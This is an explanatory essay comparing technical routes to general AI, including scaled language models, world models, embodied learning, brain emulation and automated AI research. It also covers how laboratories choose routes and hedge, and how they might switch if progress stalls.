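# Which Routes to General AI Will Be Tried, and by Whom

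## What counts as a route to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A route is a technical approach by which someone hopes to reach AGI. Researchers have proposed several very different routes: training ever larger language models, teaching a machine to model the physical world, letting it learn through a body, copying the brain, and simulating evolution. Most commercial money goes into language models, while the other routes depend largely on smaller companies, academic institutes and governments.

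### The terms

Companies tend to define AGI in ways that suit them. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three definitions. Google DeepMind's, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", is nearly the same as the definition above. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is narrower, because it counts only work that someone would pay for, and stricter, because the systems must outperform people rather than match them. Microsoft describes the common understanding as parity with humans at all tasks, a standard that no single person could meet. The paper also cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that may settle a contractual question but doesn't specify what the system can do.

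If general AI is defined loosely enough, it already exists and there is nothing left to forecast. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, took roughly that position in a 2026 interview, published in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. He said we already have AGI if the term means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks, but the question is open if it means a system with self-awareness.

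A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a web of simple units with adjustable connections. Engineers train it to predict text, and often images and sound, and then train it further to follow instructions and reason. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths, called parameters, to make the right token more likely next time.

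Scaling means improving a system by giving the same basic method more computation, data and parameters. Compute is the computation available for training and running models, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute needed.

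People who favour scaling rely on the "scaling law". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as a rule of thumb, like Moore's law for chips, that a network's power grows with its size, its training data and its computational resources. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese LLM company Zhipu, thinks the law "still has a long way to go" but that it does not guarantee general AI.

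An organisation's main bet is the route that gets most of its money. A hedge is a smaller route that it funds at the same time, and a fallback is one that it takes up only if the main bet stalls. If that happens, an organisation with a hedge already has people, data and working code for another route, while one with only a fallback has to find them. Hannas and colleagues warned in January 2025 that a Western "monoculture" of LLM research could leave developers badly placed to switch if LLMs disappoint. LLMs have improved a great deal since then, which makes a stall less likely than it looked, but it would be just as awkward if it happened.

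The same project can be a main bet for one actor and a hedge for the field. This is often true of projects at neolabs, which are recently founded, privately funded laboratories that put research ahead of products and often pursue approaches the large laboratories neglect.

### Turing's two proposals, and three questions

Researchers have faced a choice between routes since the field began. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described building a thinking machine by taking "a man as a whole" and replacing every part with machinery. Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, quotes his list of parts: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, "handling servo-mechanisms" and an electronic brain, which might stay in one place and control the body from a distance. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing also proposed a "brain" with almost no body,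 having at most organs of sight, speech and hearing, which would work on chess, Go, bridge and codebreaking. He returned to the choice in 1950, describing a machine with "the best sense organs that money can buy" that a teacher would train to speak English. He advised researchers to pursue both approaches.

Either machine could be what Turing called a child machine, one that starts simple and acquires intelligence through education. He worked out some versions in detail, including a random network of neuron-like units and an incomplete program whose teacher sent a "pain" signal to cancel tentative lines of code or a "pleasure" signal to make them permanent. Turing tried to train the second kind with a person following the rules on paper, and found the result "disappointing" because it learnt so slowly. He also compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations,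 and the researcher's choices to natural selection. He hoped the process would run faster than evolution.

Turing expected a machine without a body to do well at cryptography but struggle with languages, which seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. LLMs have since learnt languages without either, which is some reason to be cautious about ranking routes from first principles.

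Turing called the robot probably the "sure" way of producing a thinking machine. He also called it "too slow and impracticable", and dropped it. There is no contradiction here, because three separate questions are in play:

- Would the route work? Turing thought it probably would.
- Will anyone try it? Turing did not, and colleagues joked about a robot that would "live on twigs and scrap iron". The roboticist Rodney Brooks revived the idea in the 1990s with Cog, a robot with a head, torso, arms, cameras and an off-board brain.
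- Would it get there first? "Too slow" suggests not.

People often confuse whether a route can reach AGI with whether anyone will try it. An argument that LLMs cannot reach AGI is not evidence that companies will stop funding them, and a heavily funded route may still fail. The opposite happened with Cog, where more than forty years passed before anyone seriously tried an approach that its inventor thought sound.

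### Seven routes

Scaled language models are the best-funded route. Their backers are betting that a network can't become very good at predicting text, images and sound without learning the regularities in the world that produced them. Critics answer that the network learns only from descriptions of the world. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls these models "derivative representations of reality". Some backers expect the final advances to general AI to come from automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If this process becomes self-sustaining, it is called recursive self-improvement, and it might produce a machine that is no longer an LLM.

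A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions, so a planner can use it to test many actions before taking one in reality. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued for this approach at a Beijing conference in June 2023. PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), a news item on the talk, reports that he asked how a machine could learn how the world works and predict the results of its actions, as animals can. He also complained that AI systems went from input to output in a fixed number of steps and so could not really plan. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering have since eased that limit, but his point about predicting physical consequences does not depend on that limit.

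A system that learns from experience uses its own successes and failures instead of human examples. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Turing's pleasure and pain signals were an early version. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. The approach is attractive because the system isn't limited to what people already know. LeCun objected in the same talk that it needs a huge number of trials, which are hard to run almost everywhere outside board games.

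Embodied AI learns by sensing and acting through a physical or simulated body. Its supporters hold that words get their meaning from contact with things, and that a machine without such contact can only guess at that meaning. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, describes a virtual child named Tongtong. She started in a small room with toys on a desktop, where she learnt to pick up objects and pile them. Her makers then gave her a larger room to walk about in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine and simulated relatives.

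Two routes to general AI draw on the brain and are easily confused. Brain-inspired AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying a particular one, as in spiking neural networks, whose units signal in timed pulses as neurons do. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's structure and dynamics on a computer. Brain-inspired AI requires some idea of which mechanisms matter, while a good enough emulation could in principle succeed without a theory of intelligence but would require recording the brain in extraordinary detail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected emulation work to contribute to brain-like AI before it produced even a crude emulation. If he is right, emulation might not be the first route to reach general AI, even if it is feasible and seriously attempted.

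Simulated evolution starts with a population of candidate programs or networks, tests them, keeps the better ones, copies those with random changes, and repeats. Nobody has to know in advance what a mind needs, but the computer must run and score many candidates. LLM training corrects one network by its errors and has no population of candidates, so Huang's term for it, "evolutionary generation", is a metaphor.

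### Two earlier divisions

According to Hannas and colleagues, Huang used to divide the field into three paths. The first is information models, which get their ability from very large datasets and a lot of compute. The second is embodied models, which learn by reinforcement from the rewards their own actions bring. The third is brain emulation, to which his academy was heavily committed. At the time, he thought general AI would need all three together.

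Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies the routes differently and has a higher target than AGI, an intellect far beyond people in virtually every domain. Katja Grace's study notes from that year, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, list his five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The last three improve human thinking, for instance by genetic engineering, but do not themselves produce a general AI, so they do not count as routes here. They could still matter indirectly, since cleverer people might build AGI sooner or more carefully.

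What remains of Bostrom's list is very coarse just where the money now is. His first heading covers nearly everything that companies argue about today. It even takes in simulated evolution, which a blog summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), describes as genetic algorithms on sufficiently fast computers. Huang's list is better at separating present-day projects but has no place for evolution. The fit between the two is approximate:

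| Route | What its backers count on | Nearest heading in Huang | Heading in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled language models | More data, parameters and compute | Information models | Artificial intelligence |
| World models | Predicting the results of actions | None of its own | Artificial intelligence |
| Learning from experience | Rewards for the system's own actions | Embodied models, in part | Artificial intelligence |
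| Embodied learning | Contact with real or simulated surroundings | Embodied models | Artificial intelligence |
| Brain-inspired AI | Mechanisms found in brains | Brain emulation | Artificial intelligence |
| Whole brain emulation | An accurate copy of one brain | Brain emulation | Whole brain emulation |
| Simulated evolution | Selection among many variants | None | Artificial intelligence |

Bostrom argued that having several possible paths makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. This is true, but a path that nobody funds adds almost nothing, and the size of the effect also depends on how independent the paths are. For illustration, suppose each of five paths has a 20% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but if all five face the same obstacle, it stays near 20%.

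### Why routes blend, and how to sort the mixtures

The boundaries between routes were never firm. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, a 2019 paper, recognised only two approaches, one from computer science and one from neuroscience, and presented a chip that could run both. LLMs have since become a common addition to other approaches. A robot, for example, needs common sense about objects such as cups and doors. Learning this through physical trial and error takes years, but an LLM already has much of it in verbal form. Typically, the LLM receives an instruction and a description of the scene and writes a list of sub-tasks, which a separate controller turns into movements. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, quoted in a report on embodiment by Hannas and colleagues, says that the LLM "can serve as the brain of the robot".

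Routes once considered separate can also merge. Huang now says that the path to AGI has been found and that it is next-token prediction, extended from language to every other kind of data. His academy's model Emu3 turns text, images and video into tokens and predicts them all by the same method. The researchers then added robot actions as another kind of token, and by Huang's account the result matched purpose-built robot models on CALVIN, a test of long manipulation tasks. That claim should be treated with some caution, since he runs the institute that built the model. He now treats what he once listed as a separate path as more data for next-token prediction.

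It is better to classify a project by the source of progress its backers are counting on to get from present systems to AGI than by counting its components. An ingredient is that source if the backers would no longer expect to reach AGI without it. Where nobody has stated a plan, a fair guide is what the project spends its next large sum of money on, such as training compute for a general model, robots and practice time, or brain scans.

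By this rule, a robot with an LLM planner is on the embodied route only if its makers expect bodily practice to produce general intelligence, which they often don't. The Xialan S02, a Chinese humanoid for malls and convention centres, is a product rather than a route to AGI, since its users choose which company's LLM runs it. Emu3 belongs with scaled models despite the robot arm, and Tongtong belongs with embodied learning although it has no physical body. An LLM that gets extra reinforcement learning to reason better is still on the language-model route, unless its builders intend experience to replace human data as the main source of learning. Automated AI research belongs to the route of the system doing the research, currently LLMs, until its results shift the main spending to another route.

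Some projects will fail the test because two ingredients are equally indispensable. The report should name both, with the better-funded one first. Where an organisation's statements and spending don't match, the spending should count for more, since a company can describe the same laboratory as a robotics venture or an AGI project to different investors.

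## How an organisation chooses a route, and when it would switch

An organisation's spending shows which route it has chosen, but its leaders may not think that route is the most likely to work. They also have to consider what success would be worth, how much money and time it would take, and what they already own, so two organisations that agree completely about the science can still choose different routes.

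### A simple model of the choice

Suppose an organisation gives a route a chance p of reaching AGI, expects success after T years, and values it at V when it comes. It discounts later money at a yearly rate r, so a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars now. If C is what it would still have to spend, the net value of trying the route is

p × V / (1 + r)^T − C

C excludes money already spent, so existing data centres, trained staff and working code lower it only on routes that can use them.

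This example and its figures are invented. Two laboratories both believe that scaled language models have a 30% chance of reaching AGI in five years, at a total cost of $60 billion, and that a new brain-inspired method has a 10% chance of doing so in ten years, for $2 billion. Success would be worth $200 billion either way. Both laboratories discount at 10% a year and pay their costs at the start. The only difference between them is that one is compute-rich and already owns $45 billion of data centres that suit language models. We assume for now that nobody else would pay anything for these data centres.

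| Route | Chance × discounted value | Net value, compute-rich laboratory | Net value, compute-poor laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled language models | $37.3 billion | 37.3 − 15 = +$22.3 billion | 37.3 − 60 = −$22.7 billion |
| Brain-inspired method | $7.7 billion | 7.7 − 2 = +$5.7 billion | 7.7 − 2 = +$5.7 billion |

The laboratory with a lot of compute chooses language models and the one with little chooses the brain-inspired method, although both think language models are three times as likely to work. So when a small company chooses an unusual route, that is weak evidence that its founders think the popular one will fail, because the unusual route may be the only one they can afford.

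The compute-rich laboratory should also fund the brain-inspired method as a hedge. If the two methods' chances of success are independent, and a second AGI arriving five years after the first would be worth nothing, the hedge pays off only in the 70% of cases where language models fail. Its net value is 0.7 × 7.7 − 2, or about $3.4 billion. On these numbers every rich laboratory should have a hedge, so if one doesn't, the reason is probably something outside the model.

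This choice depends heavily on the assumption about resale. If the compute-rich laboratory could sell its data centres for more than about $16.5 billion, it would do better to sell them and back the brain-inspired method. Real chips are scarce and do have resale value, but their scarcity also keeps newcomers out. Fortune (2026) reported that neolabs may be having trouble getting enough chips, because the established laboratories buy so many that Nvidia gives them priority, and Google makes its own. A compute-poor laboratory may be unable to buy enough chips for the language-model route at any realistic price.

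The organisation with the most chips may not have the most available for experiments. Large laboratories have to divide theirs between research, training the next model and serving customers. Many neolabs have no customers yet and can put most of their compute into research.

### What the model leaves out

The example assumed patient investors who wanted 10% a year. If they wanted 30%, the brain-inspired method's 10% chance of $200 billion in ten years would be worth $20 billion ÷ 13.8, or about $1.45 billion, today. That is roughly half a billion less than the $2 billion it costs. Language models would still have a net value of $1.2 billion for the compute-rich laboratory, so less patient investors would rule out the hedge before the main bet. Hannas and colleagues make a similar point about countries. They suggest that, other things being equal, China's state-directed approach may do better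 than a profit-driven Western one that seeks quick wins, though other things are seldom equal.

Pressure for revenue can also drive out the people who would work on a hedge. Jerry Tworek ran OpenAI's team for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he left to explore research that is "hard to do at OpenAI". The outlet interpreted this as a dig at the company's focus on products and revenue.

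Past spending also makes a laboratory less likely to switch. In the example, the compute-rich laboratory would prefer the brain-inspired method only if its confidence in language models fell from 30% to below 17%. If it had already built more, and had only $5 billion left to spend, its confidence would have to fall below 9%. This lock-in doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Skills probably make it worse, because researchers who have spent a decade on language models would be near-beginners at anything very different, and they are the people a chief executive would ask whether to switch.

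When other companies imitate one that is locked into a route, the whole field converges on that route. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* names two economic processes that may be reducing the variety of research and reinforcing each other. Economies of scale and scope favour a few large efforts whose costs can be spread over many uses. Collective choice problems arise when each researcher gains by joining the popular method, with its better tools and bigger audience, even though the field would be safer if some worked on other methods. Managers also have a personal incentive to copy the leader, since if they fail, they won't be the only ones.

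Hannas and colleagues quote François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, as saying that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". They add that commercial promotion of LLMs has already made it harder for American academics to pursue alternatives. If so, unfashionable ideas are losing support even in universities, which would normally keep them alive.

Governments may also care about whether they can control the result. Hannas and colleagues argue that LLMs are awkward for Chinese censors because nobody can fully inspect their inner workings. Zhu Songchun, whose institute built the virtual child Tongtong, proposes a system driven by built-in values instead. Hannas and colleagues suggest that this would suit a ruling party that wants AI to follow its ideology. In the model, a government with this motive attaches a higher V to a controllable AGI, so it may fund a route that it thinks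 is less likely to work. How much this motive matters in Beijing has to be judged from the evidence on China.

Rules that limit compute could also redirect research. A cap on very large training runs would lower p for language models but not for methods that need little compute. In the example, a cap that pushed p below 17% would make even the compute-rich laboratory change its main bet. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a similar argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects the successor to LLMs to need so little compute that tens of thousands of actors could train it, so monitoring giant data centres would help only slightly. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help the people trying to replace them, who can say they dislike LLMs too and that their own work is safer. His evidence is that researchers already describe such work with words like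 "controllability" and "robustness". This shows how they might win sympathy, but not that any rule has yet redirected money or people.

### What would count as a stall, and who would notice

An LLM laboratory would switch routes if its confidence fell far enough, and the obvious cause would be a stall, in which it increased training compute as planned but did not get the expected improvement. Diminishing returns alone are not a stall, as Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, explained in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the compute used to train it, so each equal step needs a multiple of the compute that the last one needed. If one step takes ten times as much, the next takes ten times as much again, and laboratories have budgeted for that.

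Even then they would need to rule out other explanations. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) wrote a debate between an invented believer in scaling and an invented sceptic. The sceptic pointed out that Google's Gemini Ultra had used almost five times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 and scored about the same. The believer replied that Google had not caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. Models have improved enormously since, so this was a false alarm, though a careful observer could have raised it in good faith. Progress can also appear to stall because a data centre is late or because models already score near the maximum on a benchmark. A convincing stall would have to appear at several laboratories, on tests that are still hard, and last longer than one generation of models.

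An obstacle would also have to persist after attempts to patch the existing method before an organisation switched routes. Patel's sceptic thought that good text was about to run out, and that there was no solution if models couldn't learn from synthetic data or from playing against themselves. He also said that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. Laboratories then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and progress continued. The people who predicted that progress would stall had identified a real constraint, but they underestimated how much could be done about it without changing route.

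There is a long record of such mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues against answering every rising trend with the remark that all exponentials eventually flatten into S-shaped curves, or sigmoids. The remark is true, but it doesn't help predict when a given trend will flatten. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, a summary of the post, lists some forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early. They include official forecasts of solar power, which were too low year after year, and one from a Wharton paper that fitted a sigmoid to measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

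The laboratories would know about a real stall first, because they see the failed training runs that nobody publishes. Patel said a friend at one of them had complained that nothing worth reading comes out any more. McGrew said that, while at OpenAI, he would read an academic paper and realise that the company had found the same thing long before. Investors and governments would find out later, and a company raising money would have good reason not to tell them sooner.

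### Alexander's case for a quick switch

Alexander thinks a stall would not delay AGI very much. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he argues that new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning extra compute into results. LLMs still improve with extra compute, so he thinks the leading laboratories won't risk anything else. If that improvement stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try the proposals they already have. He expects one of these to work and scaling to resume where it left off.

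The model above supports him about the main bet, but not the idea that laboratories would ignore alternatives entirely, since a $2 billion hedge was worth having even while confidence in LLMs was high. One of his readers, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought that the companies must already be working on every available approach because they are in a race, though not at full strength. Practical problems can also leave a method unused for years. Another reader doubted that continual learning, in which a model goes on changing its parameters after release, was worth scaling up while companies were training a new model every couple of months. Each business customer would need its own copy, and would have to start again at every upgrade.

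Alexander also estimates how long the wait for a new paradigm might be, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. He doesn't write out the formula, but it is short. Suppose that the last comparable advance came a years ago and the next will come in R years. If today is a random moment between the two, the fraction of the interval already past, a/(a + R), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years if that fraction is at least a/(a + t). So

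P(next advance within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017, so a = 9 and the formula gives 3/12, or 25%, at three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so a = 16 and the chance reaches 25% at five and a third years, which he rounds to five. He concludes that even people who are sure that AGI needs another advance of this size should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. The chance reaches 50% much later, at nine years when a = 9 and sixteen years when a = 16.

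The result depends heavily on which past advance one counts. Alexander's own list offers several others:

| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | Wait for a 25% chance | Wait for an even chance | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
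| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5⅓ years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, 1967 | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

Someone who thinks LLMs lack only a trick like chain of thought gets an answer nine times as high as someone who thinks the field went wrong in the 1960s. The formula turns an opinion about how much is missing into a date, but provides no evidence for that opinion.

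The formula also ignores every gap except the current one. Alexander lists four advances at least as large as the transformer, in the 1950s, 1967, 2010 and 2017, so the average gap is roughly 21 years. If such advances arrive at random at that steady rate, the chance of one within three years is about 13%, half of his figure. He would answer that AI now has far more researchers than it had in 1980, and may soon have AIs doing research too. That is a fair reason to give the recent past more weight. The 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010 doesn't refute the formula either. Someone who applied it in 1976 would have given a 21% chance that the next advance was at least 34 years away, as it turned out to be.

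A more serious difficulty is that the next big advance may not fix whatever stopped LLMs. It might transform robotics instead, or AGI might need two advances, one after the other. Patel's sceptic similarly thought that a new architecture could fix the shortage of data only with a bigger jump in efficiency than the one from LSTMs, the previous network design, to transformers, which had taken over twenty years. Patel himself thought there was a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040, and that AGI would take much longer if scaling failed. Alexander treats a stall as an interruption of a few months, whereas Patel in 2023 saw no other route to AGI.

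### Would there be anything to fall back on?

Hannas and colleagues also doubted that a replacement would be ready, which is why they warned about a Western monoculture in their paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They suggested that China might repeat its success in solar panels by making a similar commitment to alternatives to LLMs. Its government decided early in the century to lead the solar panel industry and invested for years, and the country now makes at least 75% of the world's panels.

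The comparison with solar panels is weaker than it looks. China's lead there came from factories, suppliers and falling unit costs, which take rivals years to match, whereas a new learning algorithm can be copied from a paper. If a Chinese institute published one that worked, an American company with spare data centres might get more out of it than the inventors.

The history of reasoning models is the best available test, and it partly supports both sides. McGrew says that OpenAI began to develop the idea seriously in 2021. It released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed within a few months. This closely matches what Alexander predicts, since returns to the old method were diminishing, a new one was available, and the industry switched in less than a year. But the new method was available because OpenAI had funded it for three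 years while the old one still worked. Even an obvious improvement took time. The team knew while training o1 that it wanted the model to use tools as it reasoned, but needed another six months to release one that could.

Reasoning was also an easy case because it was an addition to LLMs, so the companies kept their models, chips and staff. McGrew counts transformers, scaled pretraining and reasoning as three parts of the same approach, and expects that in 2035 nobody will be able to name a fourth, though he half hopes to be wrong. His example therefore shows how fast laboratories can extend a route, but is weak evidence of how fast they could leave it.

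How long a real departure would take probably depends on the route. If a new method needs only code and the chips that laboratories already have, Alexander's figure of a few months is believable. A company that had to collect experience from thousands of robots, or record a brain in detail, couldn't finish the work in a few months, however many data centres it owned. CSET's warning applies most strongly to these slower routes.

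### Byrnes's successor

Byrnes disagrees with both sides, because he expects a successor to LLMs that the large laboratories would have no special advantage in building. He thinks LLMs will never reach AGI, but he sets a higher bar for AGI than matching people at most cognitive tasks. The AI would have to be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects a different class of learning algorithm to meet that bar, one that works more like the brain. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, describes this successor as based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions, another predicts how well things will turn out, and prediction errors help train both.

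His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The design has to fit in a rather small genome. It changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet it was enough for science and rockets. He argues that a powerful algorithm therefore exists that nobody has yet worked out, which is hard to deny. It is less clear that the algorithm is simple enough for a small group to find, or that LLMs can't reach the same abilities by other means. He states the latter as a belief and doesn't argue for it.

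The numbers that he attaches to the idea would upset most plans for switching:

- **Compute.** A system at human level might need a thousandth of the training compute used for LLMs in 2022. He cites 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which would make it about 2 × 10²², within reach of a gaming graphics card or a few data-centre chips.
- **Research.** Getting from the first impressive results to an intellect far beyond people might take 0 to 30 person-years of work.
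- **Warning.** This would take at most about two years, and possibly no time at all.
- **Date.** The new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, counting from 2025, though he says that nobody knows.

Byrnes and Alexander differ little about the date, but they disagree about where the successor starts. Lindy's law, with the transformer as the last advance, gives a 36% chance of another within five years and 74% within 25, so someone could easily hold both views on timing. Alexander expects the successor to start at the level where LLMs stopped and continue at the same rate. In Byrnes's account, it starts far below LLMs, as an obscure line of research with a few niche uses, and struggles to attract money or attention until it can do something LLMs can't, by which time it is nearly finished. A laboratory that waited for LLMs to stall and then looked for the most impressive alternative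 could easily overlook such a successor.

A reply beneath the essay argues that the change would be more gradual. Someone would first build a worse version of the new algorithm, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and run it on a very large cluster to make up the difference. That system could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could do the same on a gaming card. Developers would also combine the early version with LLMs and let it imitate people, because that would give useful results sooner. In both cases, the companies with the most compute would see the change coming and probably lead it.

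Byrnes and the reply both use game-playing programs as evidence. He says that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learnt from its own games, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. The reply says that going from skilled to far beyond human level took 30 to 300 times more compute, and that computers took many years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go. The reply seems more persuasive, since new methods usually work badly before they work well, and anyone with a large cluster has a strong incentive to run them while they still work badly. But it assumes that the large laboratories are paying attention to the right obscure idea at that stage.

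### Evidence that would decide between them

The most useful evidence would come from a large laboratory adopting a method that did not grow out of LLMs. If a full-scale training run followed the first convincing demonstration within months, Alexander would be right about switching, and CSET's worry would apply mainly to routes that need new hardware or data. If several companies tried to switch and spent years rebuilding their teams, the worry would be justified. The size of the hedges matters too, since a team of ten exploring an idea is very different from one that has already trained a large model on it. Laboratories publish little about their hedges.

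The best test of Byrnes's view is to compare methods at equal compute. He points out that different algorithms already have different scaling curves, as LSTMs and transformers do. If a rival method trained on a handful of chips began to beat LLMs trained with the same compute on tasks that involve learning something new, he would have strong evidence, even if the best LLMs remained far ahead overall. His critic would look right if new methods kept arriving as additions to LLMs and were useful only on large clusters. If an LLM-based system founded a company and took it to $1 billion a year unaided, the premise of Byrnes's argument would be false. In 2025 he expected the question of whether LLMs can reach general AI to be settled "quite soon". Evidence for the method he expects to succeed LLMs might come much later, since by his account it would stay unimpressive until two years or less before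 it got there.

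## The main route of the leading laboratories, and their hedges

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are making the same main bet. They train a large language model, improve it with reinforcement learning, run it as an agent for hours at a time, and hope eventually to have it build its successor. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls that last step the dominant working theory of AGI in the leading American laboratories. Some Chinese companies automate their coding in much the same way without calling it a route to AGI.

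### From predicting text to doing research

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. It picks up facts, programming languages and a good deal of common sense, but it also learns to imitate the bad arguments and broken code in the data.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. In a common version, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. The score sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from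 the task. A laboratory therefore needs a constant supply of tasks that its model can do only some of the time, and a reliable way to mark them. Both are much easier to provide for programming than for deciding which research project deserves a year's work.

An agent is a model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as editing a file or starting a test, reads the result, and chooses again until the job is finished. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden jump in ability. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, measures software tasks by how long they would take a person. By that measure, Anthropic's models could manage tasks of about four minutes in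 March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. They succeeded at tasks of those lengths only half the time, so few people would leave such an agent unsupervised for 12 hours' worth of work.

In the last step, agents do AI research. An agent proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the results and tries again. If the change works, it goes into the next model, which should be a better researcher. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called automated research a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

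### If an idea is missing

Normally, a company whose progress stalled would have to choose another route and start building it. A laboratory with thousands of automated researchers could instead have them test many replacements for whatever had stopped working and adopt the best, whether or not it resembled a language model. The laboratory would only have to make language models good enough at research to find the answer, so it wouldn't have to decide now between world models, brain-inspired methods and the rest.

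Anthropic makes a similar argument in an essay. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says its model, Claude, already does this well. It also suggests that research taste, meaning a sense of which problems and results matter, might be another skill that models lack at first and then acquire.

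Automated researchers would need the judgment of a great researcher, and Anthropic accepts that more compute and data may not produce it. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, which a person would presumably have to come up with. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve.

The seriousness of the difficulty depends on what is missing. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has named continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as missing pieces, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Continual learning would be fairly easy to test automatically, by giving a model a series of new tasks and checking whether it gets better at them without forgetting the old ones. Agents could try thousands of variations against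 that test. They would have much more trouble with an idea that nobody knew how to test for.

Hassabis has also proposed testing this harder ability by seeing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905, as Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes. He still expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, and by AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain.

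His colleague Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. These aren't plans for reaching AGI. But Genewein separates paradigm shifts from self-improvement, whereas a company that relies on automated research instead of a fallback needs self-improvement to produce new paradigms.

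### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, claims that the company met its intern goal on time. The company uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This figure counts all the time agents spend running, whether or not their work is useful.

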